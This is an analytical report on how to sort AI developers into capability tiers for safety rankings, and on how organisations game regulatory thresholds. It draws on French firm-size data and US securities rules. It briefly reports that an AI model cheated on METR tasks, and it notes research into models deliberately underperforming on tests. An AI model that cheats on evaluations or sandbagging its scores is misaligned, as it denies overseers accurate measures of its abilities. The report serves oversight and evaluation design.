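*AI Benchmark Report* (2026), using figures from OpenLM.ai, lists ratings between 1504 and 1510 for the top five models in June 2026. By the formula, a six-point lead means winning 50.9% of the votes. Arena would need roughly 13,000 votes on direct contests between two such models to distinguish that lead from a tie, though votes on their contests with other models would also help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 43 points behind the leader and would still win 44% of the votes against it.

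The same five models span 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Arena's voters probably miss much of this difference because everyday questions don't need the strongest model and few people can check answers to very hard questions. A top-ten cut-off on Arena, like the one the AI Safety Index uses, may therefore separate models that voters can barely tell apart.

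The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on nearly 40 tests and uses the approach of Ho and colleagues' capability scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows a curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from the overlapping results. Two models can then be compared even if one took mostly easy tests and the other mostly hard ones, as long as enough other models took both kinds. In Epoch AI's data, for example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index score of about 142 got 78% on a mock mathematics competition but only 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

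The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it intends equal distances to represent equal gains. A cutoff between tiers therefore has to be a number of points below the leader, because a fraction of the leader's score, such as half, would be meaningless. Training compute does allow a fractional cutoff, such as a tenth of the leader's.

The 90% intervals for recent leading models' scores extend roughly 2 or 3 points either way. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds results and recalculates everything. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in one edition of the data and 153.06 in another. A model can also be strong in one field yet score low overall. This matters for a safety ranking because a specialised biology model could be dangerous without being good at much else.

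METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The result is easier to interpret than an index score. But METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) judges the measure close to saturation because leading models fail only a few of the tasks.

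| Measure | What it measures | Main source of error | Which developers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | which answers people prefer | leading models nearly tie | those whose models visitors can try |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | general ability across many tests | 2 or 3 points either way, plus recalculation | those with at least four test results, so few small developers |
| METR time horizon | length of task a model completes half the time | too few long tasks | those whose models METR has tested |

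Epoch's index is the most practical of these for drawing tiers, but it covers leading developers far better than small ones. Sarvam AI and IBM don't appear in the September 2026 data. Anyone compiling the tiers would have to test those companies' models themselves or assume that an unscored developer belongs in the lower tier. That assumption is usually right, but it would give a capable newcomer a reason to avoid tests.

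### How far behind the leader is still the frontier?

Some definitions of frontier AI are based on how much time separates a system from the leading ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the leading systems across a wide range of tests.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* similarly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. The Forum uses this definition for its own membership and accepts tests of dangerous abilities as well as ordinary benchmarks. Under this wording, an unreleased model can qualify as a frontier model, but other developers' models don't have to outperform it to qualify.

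Applied to Epoch AI's data for 1 September 2026, the one-year rule compares developers' models with GPT-5, the best model that was at least a year old, which scored 150. Ten developers had a higher-scoring model: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai and Thinking Machines. They include every company in the AI Safety Index except Mistral, plus two that the index leaves out.

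An advantage of a one-year rule is that developers know in advance where the line will be. It rises to 153 on 18 November 2026, a year after Gemini 3 Pro's release, and to 155 on 11 December, a year after GPT-5.2 Pro's. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 152, would fall below the line in November, but the company has known the score it needs since the previous year and has since released a newer model. By contrast, a line set some number of points below the leader can move as soon as a rival releases a better model.

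However, a year doesn't always cover the same amount of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models before them. A one-year rule therefore allows developers to trail by more than twice as many points as it would have before. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would cause the opposite problem, leaving very few systems in scope. I expect that effect to be smaller than it sounds, because slower leaders are easier to catch.

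They also concede that cruder measures, such as compute, revenue and spending, are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why laws prefer them.

### Nine developers and three lines

At 14 points a year, a line 10 points below the leader represents a lag of about nine months, a 15-point line about 13 months, and a 20-point line about 17 months. The 15-point line is therefore close to the one-year definitions. The table applies all three lines to the companies in the AI Safety Index, using each company's highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

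| Developer and best model | Score | 90% interval | Behind the leader | 10-point line (152.5) | 15-point line (147.5) | 20-point line (142.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 | upper | upper | upper |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.8 | upper | upper | upper |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5.4 | upper | upper | upper |
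| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 6.1 | upper | upper | upper |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 6.3 | upper | upper | upper |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 7.3 | upper | upper | upper |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 7.3 | upper | upper | upper |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 10.5 | lower | upper | upper |
| Mistral, Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 139.7–145.3 | 20.0 | lower | lower | upper |

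Only Z.ai and Mistral change tier, and both do so by less than the error in their scores. Z.ai misses the 10-point line by half a point, and Mistral clears the 20-point line by 0.03. A recalculation moved Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.9 points, and a change of that size would be enough to move either company across its line.

Errors in the leader's score matter more, because they move the line for everyone. If Claude Fable 5's true score were at the top of its interval, the 10-point line would rise to 155.8, and DeepSeek and Meta would join Z.ai and Mistral in the lower tier. If it were at the bottom, GPT-5.5 Pro would lead, the line would fall to 151.7, and Z.ai would move up, leaving only Mistral in the lower tier.

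The 15-point line is much safer because it falls in a wide gap, with Mistral 5 points below it and Z.ai 4.5 above. Moving the leader's score anywhere within its interval changes no developer's tier.

Even that gap doesn't last. Epoch AI has since scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at about 167. If the other scores stayed the same, the 10-point line would move to 157. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta would fall below it, and Google DeepMind would be on it. The 15-point line would move to 152, which is Z.ai's score.

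This comparison is unfair to OpenAI's rivals, since they have released newer models too. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of AI agents on tax work, includes Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, all newer than Epoch AI's September data. Anyone who sets a tier line relative to the leader needs a common cut-off date and a current score for every company. Otherwise the comparison favors the companies that Epoch AI happened to test most recently.

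### Open models widen the upper tier

The upper tier grows quickly as the line drops. Of all the developers in Epoch AI's data, not only the nine above, 8 are above the 10-point line, 11 are above the 15-point line and 13 are above the 20-point line.

One reason is that the best open models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026, about four months after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to score higher. A one-year cutoff therefore easily includes the leading open models, and perhaps also companies that download one and train it further. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends an existing frontier model's capabilities, even if it didn't train the original.

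A start-up that adapts Kimi K3 could have a very capable model and a small computing budget. Putting it in the upper tier makes sense if the ranking is about danger, but less sense if the aim is to compare companies with similar means. A tier that includes both Anthropic and this start-up would, like a single table, compare companies with very different means.

The open models may be further behind than they look. Epoch AI reports some evidence that their developers tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. It rates DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 level with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. But in the September 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same DeepSeek model scores 36, far below the 48 of Muse Spark 1.3. This difference is consistent with more aggressive tuning, though some of it may come from comparing against two versions of Muse Spark.

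### A new set of tests can empty a tier

A fixed capability line is also risky because the index behind it can change. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Moonshot as the sixth developer to reach the frontier, and all six had a model above 50 points on its index. In September it replaced one of the index's tests and added another. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI then scored 53, and Meta's best scored 48. A line fixed at 50 would have left only Anthropic and OpenAI in the upper tier.

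A relative line is less affected by a change like this, because the leader's score falls too. But the result still depends on which index is used. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers in early September, behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. In Epoch AI's data from the same week, Google ranked third among the nine companies in the table. A line drawn just below sixth place would exclude Google on the first index and include it on the second.

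### One model, several scores

The way a tester runs a model can matter as much as the choice of test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the model has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up used for every developer's model. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9% score.

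If the line between tiers were 80%, the model's tier would depend on the test set-up. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing companies, because the other models were tested under the same conditions. But a capable attacker would use whatever set-up works best, so 99.9% is the better guide to what the model can do. A ranking that sorts by danger and then compares companies fairly would ideally use both scores, but usually only one is available.

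METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, vary even more. Its estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task but might have been able to do it without cheating.

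A rough conversion shows how large this range is. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings:

4.6 × 5 = 23 points

That exceeds the gap between Anthropic and Mistral in the table. The conversion may no longer hold at such long horizons, where METR's measurements are unreliable. Even so, a tier line based on this result would depend mostly on how cheating is scored.

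A model's score also depends on its reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at its maximum setting and 43 at its lowest. A tester who wants to save money, or a developer who wants a low score, can lower the result substantially without changing the model.

### Why companies' own danger levels don't help yet

Anterola and colleagues compared the danger levels that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set for their own models in three areas, and found that the wording of those levels doesn't give a common scale.

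The differences are clearest for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's level depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. Anthropic's policy dropped cyberattacks as a category in February 2026, so it has no level for them.

Two models from April 2026 show what this does to sorting. Testers ran each one ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview six times. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards, while Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because there was no threshold to cross. Sorting by declared levels would thus have put the weaker model in the upper tier and the stronger one in the lower. (This concerns formal triggers. It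 doesn't mean that Anthropic took no precautions.)

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared threshold at the first complete attack, testing everyone with the same tools and the same limit of 100 million tokens. The limit matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

To keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But the interval they chose, known as Clopper–Pearson, has a lower end above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and the number of attempts decides a lot. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the line in 10 attempts:

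1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

In 30 attempts the chance is 79%. They want testers to set the number of attempts in advance, which stops anyone from changing it afterwards, but compilers would also need to use the same number for every company.

For biological weapons, the three companies set the lower danger level at roughly the same point, where a model helps people with limited expertise or resources make known weapons. But no single available test covers the whole process, still leaves room for higher scores, and has the backing of more than one company. Anthropic considers its own wording too vague to judge with confidence whether a model has reached the level.

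Agreement is closest on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's level requires twice the normal rate of progress for a year, and OpenAI's requires five times the normal rate for "several months". If that means three months, both levels imply the same extra progress. With r as the normal progress in a year:

(2r − r) × 1 = r and (5r − r) × 3/12 = r

Anterola and colleagues turn this into a common test of whether progress has run at five times the trend for at least three months. Using Anthropic's own scores, they calculate that Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the trend, so it didn't meet the test. The test is useful for spotting an acceleration but poor for sorting developers, because a company catching up from far behind could meet it with a model much weaker than the leader's.

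### Scores that are too high

Developers have commercial reasons to look more capable than they are. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several versions of a model privately on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of many versions raises the score even if they are identical, because some get lucky votes. Suppose all 27 of Meta's versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points. The highest rating would then be about 10 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place in June 2026. The versions presumably differed, so part of any gain would have been real.

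Developers can also choose which test results to publish. The Epoch index uses some of those results, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may be cherry-picked. To reduce the effect of selective reporting, it runs its own tests and adds results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable to the developer. This doesn't help if the developer has tuned the model to the tests.

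With a relative line, an inflated score also affects other companies. If the leader in the table gained 3 points by tuning its model to the tests, the 10-point line would rise to 155.5 and both DeepSeek and Meta would drop to the lower tier. They would then face easier questions, and readers would see fewer companies at the frontier than there really are.

### Scores that are too low

A developer that wants to avoid the upper tier's demands benefits from a low score. In the EU, for instance, a developer can use benchmark results well below those of the leading models to support a request to remove its model from the class of models with systemic risk.

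The simplest way for a developer to get a low score is to withhold its best model from the public. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers may use some dangerous systems only internally or give them only to selected customers, so tests of public products would not cover them.

Mythos Preview suggests how much a public score can miss. Epoch AI's September data has no score for it, but Anthropic calculated one using a different selection of tests. On that version of the index, Mythos Preview got 161 and the earlier Opus 4.6 got 152, a difference equal to nearly eight months of progress at the frontier. Anthropic published the figure, but a company that said nothing about such a model would look that much weaker than it was.

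Anterola and colleagues point out that a company could also delay a release to stay under their proposed threshold for the pace of progress. They would rather date each model from when the company could first use it internally, but companies don't always publish that date.

A developer can also submit its real model but test it badly, with a small token limit, poor tools or few attempts. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary effort to save money. Researchers have studied whether models can deliberately underperform on tests.

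### Checking a low score

Outside testing is the most direct check. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier developers generally. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon, which gives auditors more private information and relies less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

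Outside testing is also least common for the developers whose tier is most in doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic have regular arrangements with outside testers, but no plausible error would move either of them out of the upper tier. Brundage and colleagues describe Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent, and know of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. A small error could change the tier of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral in the table. Specialist testers probably have only a few hundred full-time staff in total, so they would improve the accuracy of the tiers more by testing those four companies' models than by retesting the leader's. The exception is that if the tier line is set relative to the leader's score, an error in that score also moves the line.

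A standard for elicitation would fix the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating. This would make results comparable and weak testing easier to spot. The GPT-6 Astra result is a reason to test each model twice, once with the common set-up and once with the best set-up the developer or an outside expert can build. The second result is the one to compare with a danger threshold. The second test costs more, though, and nobody can be sure that a better set-up doesn't exist.

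Neither step helps if the tester gets the wrong model, so developers would also have to disclose what they have internally. Whoever runs the ranking could ask each company for the date and score of its strongest model, released or not. Companies may refuse, because rivals would learn how far ahead they are. Instead, an auditor with access to the company's records could check privately that no internal model is above the cutoff and publish only that finding. The finding would need a date and perhaps should expire soon, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

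## Do organisations trim their figures to stay under a line?

Checking that a developer has no stronger model in reserve takes auditors' time, so it helps to know how often organisations change their figures to get under a line. AI thresholds are too new to give much evidence. French employment law and American audit rules have used strict thresholds for longer, and economists have studied how companies near them behave.

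### The incentive to move

A company gains by getting below a line if

B + E > C + P

B is the cost of the duties the organisation avoids, and E is the embarrassment it avoids. C is the cost of getting below the line, and P is the prestige it loses by leaving the upper tier.

In a ranking, E can be large even if nobody's conduct changes. Take the nine companies in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, and suppose the compilers had split the table after third place. (The split is artificial, since compilers would divide companies by compute or capability before scoring them.)

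| Company | One table | Split after third place | Google DeepMind then moves down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st of 9 | 1st of 3 | 1st of 2 |
| OpenAI | 2nd of 9 | 2nd of 3 | 2nd of 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd of 9 | 3rd of 3 | 1st of 7 |
| Meta | 4th of 9 | 1st of 6 | 2nd of 7 |
| Z.ai | 5th of 9 | 2nd of 6 | 3rd of 7 |
| Mistral | 9th of 9 | 6th of 6 | 7th of 7 |

The split moves Meta from fourth of nine to first of six, although its score stays at 1.32 and its grade at D+. In the real index, Meta rose only two places from the previous edition, after publishing a more detailed safety framework, among other things. One of those places came from overtaking xAI, whose grade fell from D to F.

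If Google DeepMind moved below the line, it would go from last of three to first of seven, as the last column shows. OpenAI would then be last in the upper tier and would have a reason to follow. Anthropic would gain nothing by moving because it comes first in either tier. The companies with the weakest practices in the upper tier therefore have the most reason to move below the line, though they most need the tougher comparison.

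The further a developer is above a line, the more performance it gives up by moving under it. Suppose the line is at 10^25 FLOP and a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^25. Cutting the run to 10^25 would lower a test score of 50% to about 49%, according to the relationship between compute and scores that Mertens and colleagues estimate. Cutting a run of 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 would lower a score of 50% to about 37%. Few developers would accept that to avoid some paperwork, so mainly those a little above the line would be tempted to move.

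If P is large enough, the incentive reverses. A start-up looking for investors may rather be last in the upper tier than first in the lower one, and inflate its figures to get there. If some companies trim their figures while others inflate theirs, about as many may cross the line in each direction. The number of companies on each side would look normal, even though the ones nearest the line were in the wrong tiers.

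### French firms with 49 workers

French employers that reach 50 workers must, among other duties, set up a profit-sharing plan and a works council, which represents staff in dealings with management. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied how firms respond. They had tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and focused on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing.

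The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. The French tax data show more firms with 46 to 49 workers than this pattern would predict, then a sharp drop at 50. Beyond the high 50s, the number falls smoothly again but stays below the level expected from the trend among smaller firms.

Firms also tend to stay just below the line. About 12% of firms with 49 workers had exactly 49 the following year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. In an average year about 550 firms grew past 49 workers, while about 700 grew past 47.

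Garicano and colleagues explain this with a version of the notch formula. The firm on the margin earns the same profit whether it stops at 49 workers or grows:

α f(49) − 49w = α f(n) − τwn − F

The left side is the firm's profit at 49 workers, and the right side is its profit at n workers, the most profitable size above the line. α is the manager's ability, f(n) describes how output grows with the number of workers, and w is the wage. The duties add a fixed cost, F, and multiply the cost of labour by τ.

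They estimate τ at 1.023, which means the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour, and n at about 59. A firm that could grow only a little past the line therefore stops at 49, and one that could profitably reach 60 or more accepts the duties. (F comes out slightly negative. They suggest that collecting the information the law requires may also help managers run the firm.)

The formula can be checked against company accounts. The estimated cost of the duties for a firm with 59 workers is €13,863, so the firm on the margin should earn about that much extra by growing from 49 workers to 59. The accounts suggest it would earn €13,521 extra, if investors require a 15% return on capital. The two figures are close, though a different required return would change the second one.

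Garicano and colleagues estimate that the line lowers GDP by 3.4% by keeping productive firms too small. They put the loss at 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost of the duties.

### Did the firms shrink, or just their figures?

Garicano and colleagues mostly relied on the number of workers that employers reported on their own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated that number from payroll records for 2002 to 2015. Employers send these records to the social security system, and they include the start and end date of every job. In the recalculated figures, the peak at 49 workers disappeared.

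A firm-by-firm comparison found that only 10–20% of firms declared exactly the size that the payroll records implied, so many employers seem to be careless. The share of firms declaring too few workers also rose from about 50% to 70% around the 50-worker line. Carelessness should produce the same share on both sides of the line, so it doesn't seem to explain the rise.

The size of the errors is even stronger evidence, because the errors that became more common were just large enough to bring a firm down to 49 workers. Declaring one worker too few suddenly became more common among firms that really had 50, as did declaring two too few among firms that really had 51. The pattern continued, more faintly, for firms more than 20 workers over the line.

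This was possible because almost nobody checked the number. It generally had no effect on a firm's tax bill, so tax inspectors had little reason to look at it, and labour inspectors were more interested in undeclared workers. The French statistical office trusted the number so little that in 2008 it began using payroll data instead where it could.

Whether a firm legally needed a works council depended on its number of full-time equivalents, which counts two half-time workers as one, and not on the figure in its tax return. But employees and outside unions couldn't calculate full-time equivalents because they had no access to everyone's hours. They could often find the tax return figure online.

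In practice, the duties depended on the workforce size that firms declared. According to Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49. The share hardly changed when the full-time equivalent passed 49, although the law used that measure. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern.

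Even an honest count could be hard to settle. In one case a firm paid no profit share for 2005, saying it was below the line. An auditor appointed by its works council later counted 50.31 workers for November 2004, while the employer's auditor counted 49.98. They also disagreed about two months in early 2005, and their counts differed by less than 2%. Workers sued in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures in 2017.

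### Which account is more convincing?

Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting couldn't explain much. They noted that employers who lied to the tax authorities risked heavy fines and prison, and that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. But as Askenazy and colleagues point out, those penalties and inspectors were aimed at other offences.

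Garicano and colleagues also argued that firms near the line changed in ways they had no reason to fake. Investment per worker, for instance, was unusually high just below 50. But if the number of workers is too low, investment per worker will be too high. A firm with 54 workers that declares 49 appears to invest about 10% more per worker than it does:

54 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.10

The same problem affects productivity, which also looked unusually high just below the line. The difference disappeared when Askenazy and colleagues measured productivity with the payroll figures.

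The two teams don't fully agree about the payroll data either. Garicano and colleagues counted manufacturing workers on 31 December and again saw a drop at 50, though a less clear one. Askenazy and colleagues looked at all industries and saw no clear peak or drop in any year from 2002 to 2015. Some manufacturers may therefore really have stopped at 49 workers.

Growth rates suggest that any real effect was small. Payroll data show that firms just below the line grew about as much as firms just above it. Firms that under-declared also grew about as fast as similar firms that didn't. The only sign of real restraint is that actual headcounts near the line varied slightly less from year to year.

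The French line seems to have changed what employers reported much more than it changed how many people they hired. If so, the estimated loss of 3.4% of GDP is probably too high, because it assumes firms above the line carry out the duties.

Avoiding the duties was worth a fair amount of money. Firms that declared 40 to 49 workers made about €1,100 a year more profit per worker than firms just above the line, or roughly €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing. Their figure looks too high, because it includes €29,000 for a works council budget that they describe as 0.2% of total wages. At the wage cost they use, about €20 an hour, 50 full-time workers cost roughly €1.6 million a year, and 0.2% of that is only €3,200. Correcting this lowers the amount explained by the two duties to about €14,000.

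That is still a large reward for writing down a different number. In the notch formula, B is tens of thousands of euros and C is close to zero.

Managers may also have had personal reasons. Askenazy and colleagues note that a works council takes some control away from the person who runs the firm, and that person often decides what to declare. Similarly, an embarrassing rank may matter a lot to a company's chief executive even if it costs the company little money.

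### American companies below $75 million

Companies in the United States had to do more than write down a different number to stay under one regulatory threshold. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, makes companies assess the internal controls on their accounts and have an auditor check those controls. Between 2003 and 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission let companies postpone this if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million.

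Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some exempt companies had an incentive to stay below the $75 million threshold. The exemption was temporary, so each extra year below the threshold delayed the cost of complying by a year.

A company can't easily lie about its float, because share prices are public. But it can change the float itself. Suppose outsiders hold 8 million shares at $10 each, for a float of $80 million. If the founder buys 600,000 of those shares, the float becomes:

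7.4 million × $10 = $74 million

The company is now exempt, but it has the same staff, customers and accounts as before, so its accounts need checking just as much. A dividend of 70 cents a share could have a similar effect, since the share price normally falls by about the amount paid out. In that case, shareholders would at least receive some money, and the company would be slightly smaller.

So a change can be real and still be gaming, if it doesn't reduce what the line is for.

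### Choosing the date and designing to the limit

Some lines are easy to avoid because they depend on a single day. International regulators give the largest banks a score for how much damage their failure would do, and banks with higher scores need more capital. The score has relied heavily on balance sheets at the end of the year. A bank can therefore lower its score by letting short-term loans lapse in late December and making new ones in January. Its balance sheet really is smaller on 31 December, but the bank is just as important to the financial system for the rest of the year. (A rule that averages the figure over several dates makes this harder.)

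A company can also design a product to fit just inside a limit. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips with slower connections. An A800 calculates as fast as an A100, but it was legal to export because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits. The government changed the rule a year later to cover the new chips.

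Nvidia didn't misstate anything, and a company is entitled to build what a rule allows. The slower connections did put customers at a disadvantage if they wanted to train a model on thousands of chips at once. But the government rewrote the rule because the change removed less capability than it had intended.

| Response | Example | Does it reduce what the line is for? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
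| Real reduction | a firm decides not to hire a 50th worker | yes | yes |
| Design to the limit | Nvidia's A800 and H800 | partly | yes |
| Change of ownership | a founder buys shares from outsiders | no | normally |
| Change of timing | a bank lets loans lapse over the year end | only for a few days | normally |
| Misstatement | a firm with 54 workers declares 49 | no | no |

Only the misstatement warrants punishment. The other responses call for a better line, or for compilers to accept that some companies will do what the current one allows.

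Splitting a company is harder to classify. A French firm with 50 workers could become two firms with 25 each, though it would have to file two sets of accounts and show that the two ran independently. Garicano and colleagues found the drop at 50 workers among stand-alone firms too, so splitting can't explain all of it. The drop was smaller when they counted each group's subsidiaries together, which suggests that some groups spread their workers across subsidiaries to stay under the line.

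### Other reasons for a cluster below a line

Bunching just below a line doesn't prove gaming. Askenazy and colleagues tested one innocent explanation, that many firms really did have 49 workers and declared so truthfully, but errors in the payroll records blurred the peak at 49. Such errors should have spread firms in both directions, causing a jump in firms that seemed to under-declare by one worker when the payroll showed 50, and a matching jump in firms that seemed to over-declare by one when it showed 48. They found only the jump at 50.

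Companies can also cluster below a threshold to keep benefits, even if they don't mind the duties above it. In early 2022 the Paris region had five business support programmes open only to firms with at most 49 workers. French firms with fewer than 50 workers could also give each employee up to €400 in holiday vouchers without paying social contributions on them. Removing the duties that start at 50 workers would leave these benefits, and therefore part of the notch, in place.

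Firms can cluster just below the wrong number if they misunderstand a threshold. French firms that declared exactly 50 workers had works councils less often than firms that declared 51. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that some employers wrongly thought the duty to have one began at 51. An AI developer could similarly misunderstand whether a threshold includes post-training.

Companies may also pause below a line because crossing it brings a large one-off expense, and they wait until they can afford it. Garicano and colleagues tested this by looking at firms that had employed 50 or more workers within the previous five years. Those firms should already have paid the one-off expense, but they also clustered at 49. Ongoing costs or a habit of declaring 49 every year would fit this better.

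Some clusters would exist without any line. AI developers often choose round numbers of parameters and similar amounts of data, so their training totals may fall close together. A few will also land near any given threshold by chance. Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025 put about 170 models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. If these were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the expected number in the last 3% below 10^25 would be:

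170 × log10(1 ÷ 0.97) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.1

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training run is in that last 3%. Chance alone would put about one model there, so its position is no evidence that DeepSeek trimmed anything. Four or more models would be harder to dismiss, since chance would put that many there only about 3% of the time.

### What carries over to AI

The French method would not work on a ranking of nine or thirteen companies. Garicano and colleagues could see a peak because they had tens of thousands of firms whose sizes otherwise followed a smooth curve. With so few AI developers, compilers would have to examine companies one by one, and they could easily suspect a company whose honest figure was below the line.

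Poor estimates make bunching even harder to detect. Garicano and colleagues illustrated how a peak at 49 workers fades as errors in the headcount grow. The peak was almost invisible once 90% of figures fell within a factor of about 2.3 of the truth, rather than a narrower range. Epoch AI's best estimates of training compute have wider 90% intervals, a factor of 3 either way. Developers could therefore be bunching below 10^25 FLOP without it being visible in outside estimates.

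Fast growth makes real trimming less attractive to AI developers. A French firm can stay at 49 workers for years, but a developer that stays under a fixed line has to give up a growing share of the compute it wants. Suppose it cuts a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^25, a cut of about 9%. If the compute it wants grows about fourfold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning expect for AI compute as a whole, the cut needed would be nearly 20% after a month and almost 80% after a year. Trimming might be worthwhile for one model but would be very hard to sustain as a policy, at least if the line stays fixed.

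Growth has less effect on a company's incentive to misreport. Leaving out part of a large training run is no harder than leaving out part of a small one, until the true figure is so large that nobody would believe the declared one. Even then, French firms with over 70 workers sometimes declared 49.

The French evidence is most worrying for figures that nobody audits. Employers changed the public, unchecked number on the tax return and generally left the payroll records alone. AI developers' compute figures are more like the tax return number. They also leave more room for honest disagreement, since the two auditors in the French court case were less than 2% apart, while the European Commission accepts compute estimates that may be off by 30%.

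AI developers have some reasons to be more careful with their figures than a French manufacturer with 54 workers. They are few, journalists and rivals watch them closely, and a former employee could reveal a false figure. A company that wants to sell to governments and banks also has more to lose from being caught. These pressures probably discourage outright lies more than they discourage a favourable choice of what to count, which a company can defend if asked.

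Researchers caught the French employers only because the employers had also sent a record to a different authority, for a different purpose, and could be fined for getting it wrong. The closest equivalent for training compute is a cloud company's bill. A developer that owns its chips has no such bill, so outsiders would need to check its figures against something else, such as its data centres' electricity use.

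## How could an AI developer's figures be reshaped?

A cloud company's bill shows how much computing a developer bought, but not which parts of it count toward a particular model. Suppose a developer has one model write practice problems and then trains another model on them. The developer could count only the computing used for training. That figure wouldn't be false, but it would be lower than that of a competitor that also counted the computing used to write the problems.

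*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for closing such gaps. Developers would count everything a project spends on technical work, except open resources they got free from others and work that only reduces risks to society. They could use reasonable estimates, but would have to submit itemised reports. Regulators would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and regularly update the thresholds and the counting rules.

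### One model, three totals

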